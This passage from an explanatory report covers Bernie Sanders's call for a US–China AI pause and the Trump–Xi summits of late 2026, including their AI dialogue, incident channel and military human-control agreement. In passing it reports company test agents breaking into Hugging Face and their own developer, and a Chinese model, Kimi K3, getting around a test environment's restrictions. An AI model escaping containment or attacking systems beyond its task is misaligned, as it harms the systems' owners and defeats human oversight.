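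Triolo says ordinary people in China rarely talk about AI as a threat to human existence, because technology has visibly improved their lives. A 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Xi therefore faces much less public pressure to slow AI down than Trump does.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same platform

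Sanders's most unexpected support came from the right. On Tuesday 15 September he spoke to several hundred people in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, accused Congress of being "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and repeated his demand for a treaty with Xi. Steve Bannon, the podcaster who was Trump's strategist in his first term, also spoke, and *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) describes both speeches.

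Bannon also wanted to slow AI down, but he thought Congress would take too long to pass a law. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. That position is at odds with Sanders's bill but consistent with his appeal to Trump, since only the president can negotiate with Xi. It is also more realistic than the bill, because Congress had less than four months left in its term.

Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Bannon said the United States must cut China off from American-made chips. Sanders needs China's agreement, and Xi would have little reason to give it to a government that was tightening chip controls. Bannon's support could still matter, because Trump has less to fear from the left if part of his own movement asks for the same thing, but it did not visibly change Trump's mind in the days that followed.

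Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. She and Sanders often vote together, so her support was less surprising than Bannon's, and it didn't bring any of the Republican votes a treaty would need. Sanders was also trying to win over colleagues in private, and had convened a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI the week before the assembly.

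### The company leaders at the United Nations

On 23 September the company leaders made their case in New York, where Altman addressed a United Nations Security Council session on AI. Barrett reported that, on the same day Sanders and Casar published their bill, technology executives were urging the UN to act. The session continued the executives' own campaign for pacing and was not an endorsement of the bill.

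The choice of forum suited China, which had just described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The Security Council can also impose obligations on every member state, so a resolution could cover France, Britain and the Gulf states, which Sanders's treaty leaves out. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the council could extend an agreement between Trump and Xi to the rest of the world but could not replace one.

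### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Trump's remark that only China would be happy sums up the most common objection to a pause, which is that American companies would stop, Chinese companies would carry on, and China would end up with the best AI. China might then use that AI to steal secrets, disable infrastructure or win a war. Chen's article shows that this fear is reasonable, because Chen, as China's security minister, sees the United States the same way, and American models are stronger than China's.

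The objection is strong against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would make American companies pause regardless of what China did. If Chinese companies kept going, they would catch up once the pause had lasted as long as the American lead, as the earlier arithmetic on pacing showed. The bill has no clause that would end the pause if they caught up.

This objection is weaker against the treaty, under which Chinese companies would stop too. The remaining worry is that China would cheat. As in the payoff example above, a government that doubts that its rival will pause prefers to race. Trump's posts criticized a slowdown as if the United States would be doing it alone. That was true of some of what Amodei proposed, but Sanders had asked Trump to negotiate a pause that would apply to both countries.

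How much the United States could lose depends on how far ahead it is.

### The gap in models

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, or up to a year by McGuire's estimate. But the same lead in months can mean a different gap in ability when the speed of progress changes. For OpenAI's models, a hypothetical eight-month lead meant a difference of about 0.015 in pretraining loss on the company's own code before progress accelerated in early 2026, and means a difference of about 0.104 now. If the other leading American companies have sped up as much, a Chinese company that is still eight months behind faces a much larger gap in ability than it did in 2025. It would also have more to gain from eight months of copying.

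According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies on 8 September accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the objection is somewhat weaker, because Chinese companies that depend on new American models would also slow down when those models stopped coming, and might need much longer than eight months to close an eight-month gap.

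Chinese models are already useful in some cases where American ones are not. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less helpful. That choice reflects the restrictions more than the models' ability, but customers care about both.

### The gap in computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in November that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

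If each site could devote its full capacity to the same training run, a job that took 100 days in Tennessee would take almost four years in Inner Mongolia. China has plenty of electricity, but its chips hold it back. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, because a Chinese developer can combine several data centers or rent chips abroad. An efficient developer also needs less compute for the same result, as DeepSeek showed with V3. This helps explain how China can be so far behind in computing power but only months behind in models. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI agents do more and more of the research, a country with many times as many chips can run many times as many agents, and a small lead in models could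 grow quickly.

### Why both governments fear a freeze

Based on these figures alone, one might expect the United States to welcome a pause. American companies could spend several months on safety and, at worst, end up level with China. If both countries obeyed a treaty, the companies would keep their lead.

The same figures give China reason to distrust a treaty that froze every country's AI at its current level, because China would stay in second place for as long as the treaty lasted. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Forlini that Xi was already unhappy with American efforts to contain China's AI and saw the technology as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of power. He said China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments."

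But whether a freeze would hurt China depends on what would happen without one. If China were eight months behind the United States and gaining a month every quarter, it would catch up in two years without a treaty, and a two-year pause would delay that by two years. If it started eight months behind but lost a month every quarter because it had too few chips, it would be 16 months behind after two years without a treaty. A two-year pause would keep the gap at eight months, so China would be better off signing.

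The United States, by contrast, gains from a freeze if China is catching up and loses from one if its own lead is growing. Trump says the United States will stay ahead, and Chinese leaders, according to McGuire, still believe they can take first place. If both sides are confident, each will think a pause would keep it from winning, although at least one must be wrong. A leader who was unsure whether the gap was growing or shrinking would have a better reason to sign, because a freeze would stop the gap from moving against his country.

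The terms of the pause would matter too, and Sanders's appeal did not settle whether it would limit chips or only training. If training stopped but companies could keep buying chips, the Americans would probably start again with an even larger advantage in computing power. If the pause also limited chips, China would want to know whether it could continue to build up its own chip industry, which the appeal also left open.

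### Sanders's answer to the race

Sanders's reply to the objection about China is that uncontrolled AI threatens both countries, so there would be no prize for getting there first.

The July attack gives him some support, because OpenAI's agents ended up attacking OpenAI itself. Chinese models may present the same danger. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment's restrictions at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Straits Times. A pause by American companies alone would not remove the danger, so this is a reason to prefer Sanders's treaty to his bill.

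His reply does not cover AI that a government expects to keep under control, such as a system far better than today's at hacking or planning a war. Sanders could answer that no one knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable, so both countries should stop well before it. But each leader would then have to give up a certain benefit to avoid a disaster that might never happen. Xi's government has at least acknowledged in writing that such a disaster is possible, while Trump called it a hoax ten days before the summit.

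Neither government was preparing for the talks Sanders wanted. Triolo expected Trump and Xi to begin discussing AI safety but thought any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two sides had not settled what governments should do or which models to test. George Chen thought they might discuss principles to keep criminals and terrorists from using AI against banks or power grids. Neither country wants such attacks, and preventing them would not require either to slow AI development.

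### What the polls asked

Sanders often presents himself as speaking for most Americans against a few rich men. Three polls from 2025 are relevant to that claim. Gallup conducted one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The Future of Life Institute commissioned another. YouGov conducted the third in Britain for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

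| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
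| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favor |

The 95% that Sanders cited in April as a measure of public opposition probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's poll. Only 5% of its respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so the 95% would be everyone else. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, sat on Sanders's panel that month.

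The 95% includes everyone who was unsure or wanted AI to develop more slowly under regulation, as well as the 64% who wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI. It is therefore larger than the share who want a ban or a pause. The 64% also combines two opinions. People who want to wait for proof support something like Sanders's pause, and only those who answered "never" clearly support a permanent ban. It is fair to conclude that very few Americans want an unregulated race and that a majority want superhuman AI delayed at least until it is proven safe.

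The wording helped produce that majority. Few people would reject "proven safe and controllable" as a condition for any product, and respondents did not have to consider what they would give up. Gallup's question is more useful because it included a trade-off, and 80% still preferred the rules. But supporting rules that slow AI down is closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

None of these results measures support for a treaty with China. Pollsters could better test support for Sanders's proposal by asking the same people whether they would support a pause if China agreed to one and inspectors could check it, and whether they would support one if China refused. The difference between the answers would show how much of the public shares Trump's fear of falling behind.

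On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which were among Sanders's own complaints when he first proposed to stop data center construction. These concerns are very different from a fear of superintelligence, but blocking a data center to protect the water supply still slows AI down.

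## What Trump and Xi agreed, September to December 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to start regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither meeting produced a pause or a ban, and neither government announced negotiations on one.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua, the State Council's news agency, published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

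The table compares the Chinese passage on AI with the American passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
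| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| **Name of the technology** | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of any such agreement |

Apart from the name of the technology, the passages match almost word for word, so officials from the two countries probably drafted them together. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Chinese officials have not adopted his term, "SI." When Bessent used it in New York in November, Xinhua reported it as "artificial intelligence" in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

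The talks cover the same subject under either name, but having two names would cause trouble in a treaty like the one Sanders wants. A ban on "super intelligence," as the American government now officially uses the term, would cover every chatbot, so negotiators would have to describe the banned system in other words.

On AI, Xi told Trump that their countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and that they should learn from each other's strengths, "not guard against each other," according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. Trump, however, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI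 cooperation and competition* (2026).

Soon afterwards, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control," according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A treaty with inspectors and a shared limit on training would be hard to reconcile with that position. China was warmer and called the talks an "important pathway," according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

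The United States and China have tried such talks before. In May 2024 their officials discussed AI for a day in Geneva, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

### What the incident channel could do

Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Stan reported that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz wrote that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone."

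The original hotline was a teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It let each leader explain a military move before the other misread it. When Israel attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading there only to help the ship.

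An AI channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding. Suppose that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators could have mistaken the hundreds of skilled intruders working around the clock for an American intelligence operation, and Beijing might have retaliated. Washington could have used the channel to explain that the intruders were a company's test agents, identify the computers they were using and confirm when the company had stopped them.

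However, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only a day before it disclosed its role, so an American warning could have reached Beijing at most about a day before the news did.

In this example the victim knows about the attack long before the attacker's country does. The channel would be more useful if Beijing could also use it to ask whether an American model was responsible. American officials could then have questioned the leading companies as soon as the victim noticed the attack, and OpenAI might have found the problem several days earlier. So far Bessent has described only warnings. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either country could send them about "serious incidents involving its models."

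### What the governments left undefined

Neither list of results defines an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

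The American proposal to report threats to national security would not settle the matter, because the two governments understand national security differently. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, counts AI-written political rumors as a threat to the state. American officials would be very unlikely to warn Beijing that someone was using an American chatbot to criticize the Communist Party.

It is also unclear when a model belongs to a country. Criminals in Brazil might download an open-weight Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. Neither the Chinese company that built the model nor Beijing would necessarily know about the attack. Near misses are another difficult case. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test in August, it harmed nobody, but other developers could have learned from the details.

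The United States and the Soviet Union answered similar questions in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The published terms of the AI channel do not specify which incidents to report or require either country to report them.

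Without a duty to alert the other, a government may prefer to stay silent, because an alert would reveal that one of its leading companies had lost track of its models, and perhaps what those models could do. The other government may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

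Washington would also have to learn of an incident before it could report one. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents, while the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

A separate military arrangement may eventually cover part of this gap. The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments would speed up that work. An accident involving an AI-controlled weapon might fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to decide in advance which to use.

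### The dialogue in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York nonprofit. He said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

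The exchange on testing went further than the September texts, in which the two governments promised only to exchange views. It could also help them reach a later agreement, because to stop dangerous models they would first have to agree on how to recognize one. If both tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers, for example, they could later use the same test to decide which models to restrict. They would probably share methods more readily than results, since the results would reveal what each side's models could do.

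Bessent's plan came close to what Sanders had asked for in May on technical exchange and safe models, but it left out progress towards a treaty.

In April, Bessent had criticized Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to the Capitol. Bessent's own plan could be consistent with that criticism, because officials can compare tests without giving China a say in American rules. But he had accepted that the two countries' experts had something useful to tell each other.

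Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what counts as one. Shi and Liu, reporting on Bessent's speech, wrote that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. A week later, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes reported that the talks were still due. The Korea Times had taken "the next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. If that conversation counts, they kept the promise. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview the next day describes officials comparing tests, as his speech had led people to expect they would.

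### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

The presidents talked for about an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and noted that Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem."

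Good relations between leaders can start a negotiation, as they did for Reagan and Gorbachev. But a pause or ban might have to last much longer than Trump's presidency, so good relations are a poor substitute for written terms.

Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. Xinhua kept his term in its paraphrase but used "AI" for Xi's remarks.

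Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails," a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. He did not define the term, so it could mean compulsory tests before a model's release or only the incident channel. He continued to reject strong regulation.

George Chen, the consultant who had doubted before the September summit that Xi would slow China's AI investment, told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip exports, and that the leaders might start with something easy in order to build trust. On that view, limits on AI would come after several easier agreements.

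### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent described the most specific result on AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

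Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also described the agreement as covering major actions. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The first version of the rule would forbid the automatic setting, while the second would probably allow it.

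The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who spends ten minutes approving a list of 500 targets chosen by AI is involved, but can hardly have checked each one. A stronger rule would specify what the officer must know and how much time they must have.

Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military decisions, so it does not confirm the military agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their published accounts. Xi may regard his general statement as covering military decisions, but the evidence for a more specific commitment comes from Bessent, and China could more easily disown a commitment that only the American side has described.

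Each side would also struggle to check the other's compliance. A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human order, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors could not tell which kind a country has by counting its drones.

Sanders wants to restrict what AI companies build. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would have little effect on that even if both militaries obeyed it. It would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, because they were taking part in a company's test. It could still reduce the risk that a machine's mistake starts a war.

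Bessent kept the military agreement separate from the race between the two countries. He said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead, which he considered the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A pause would stop the companies from extending that lead.

### Export controls and the dispute over copying

Both governments were also tightening their restrictions on each other's AI industries. About two weeks before Xi came to Washington, the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in July talks with the Americans.

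On 16 October, three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

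On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent said the best Nvidia chip China could buy under license was still the H200, a second-tier product, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own.

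The rule could slow some Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay would be much longer than the 14-day wait and six-week postponement Anthropic has adopted, so US chip restrictions may slow a Chinese company more than any American company has agreed to slow itself.

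These restrictions could help or hinder a treaty. They give China more reason to accept a freeze if it expects to fall further behind, and each government could offer to relax its own controls in return for a pause. But in September Xi asked Trump not to treat China as something to guard against, and two months later the administration tightened the restrictions. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that cooperating on AI would not get them better access to chips.

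The American rule may also produce information that treaty inspectors would need. To know whether it needs a license, a data center's owner has to find out which customers are Chinese and how much computing they use, and inspectors would want similar records for every large customer. For now, the United States is collecting this information to hold China back, which may make Beijing less willing to supply more of it.

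### The results compared with Sanders's appeal

| What Sanders asked for | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **A pause on advanced AI development** | None. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow down. |
| **A ban on superintelligence** | None. The military agreement that Bessent described concerns how armies use AI. |
| **A comprehensive, binding treaty** | None. Each government published its own list of political commitments, which have no legal force. |
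| **Verification, which his appeal did not mention** | None. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. |
| **His stated aim, to stop AI from acting "independently of human control"** | Xi endorsed human control in general terms. Bessent says both leaders agreed to it for major military operations. |

The dialogue could still lead to limits. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing to set up a hotline. But their experts had already spent years on verification, and both governments already wanted some kind of ban. Trump and Xi have not publicly asked their officials to study how to verify a pause, and the Trump administration has described the talks as a way to manage risks while the race continues.

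The dialogue could also make a treaty less likely. A president under pressure to act on AI can now point to regular talks and an incident channel instead of stopping the companies, which would be much harder. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that the administration does not see the talks as a first step towards binding limits.

In his account, Berkowitz did not link these results to Sanders or mention the senator's appeal. He wrote that Bessent had focused on the incident channel in his talks before the summit.

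The two summits did not satisfy Sanders. On 1 December, twelve days after the Shenzhen meeting, he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban, as Giella reported.

### The Miami meeting

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view." The presidents still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

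A wider agreement on AI in Miami looks unlikely because the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Chip exports could also cause friction. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Trump and Xi could use the meeting to settle who will staff the incident channel, what it should report and when the dialogue will meet next, since the September texts set no date after November.
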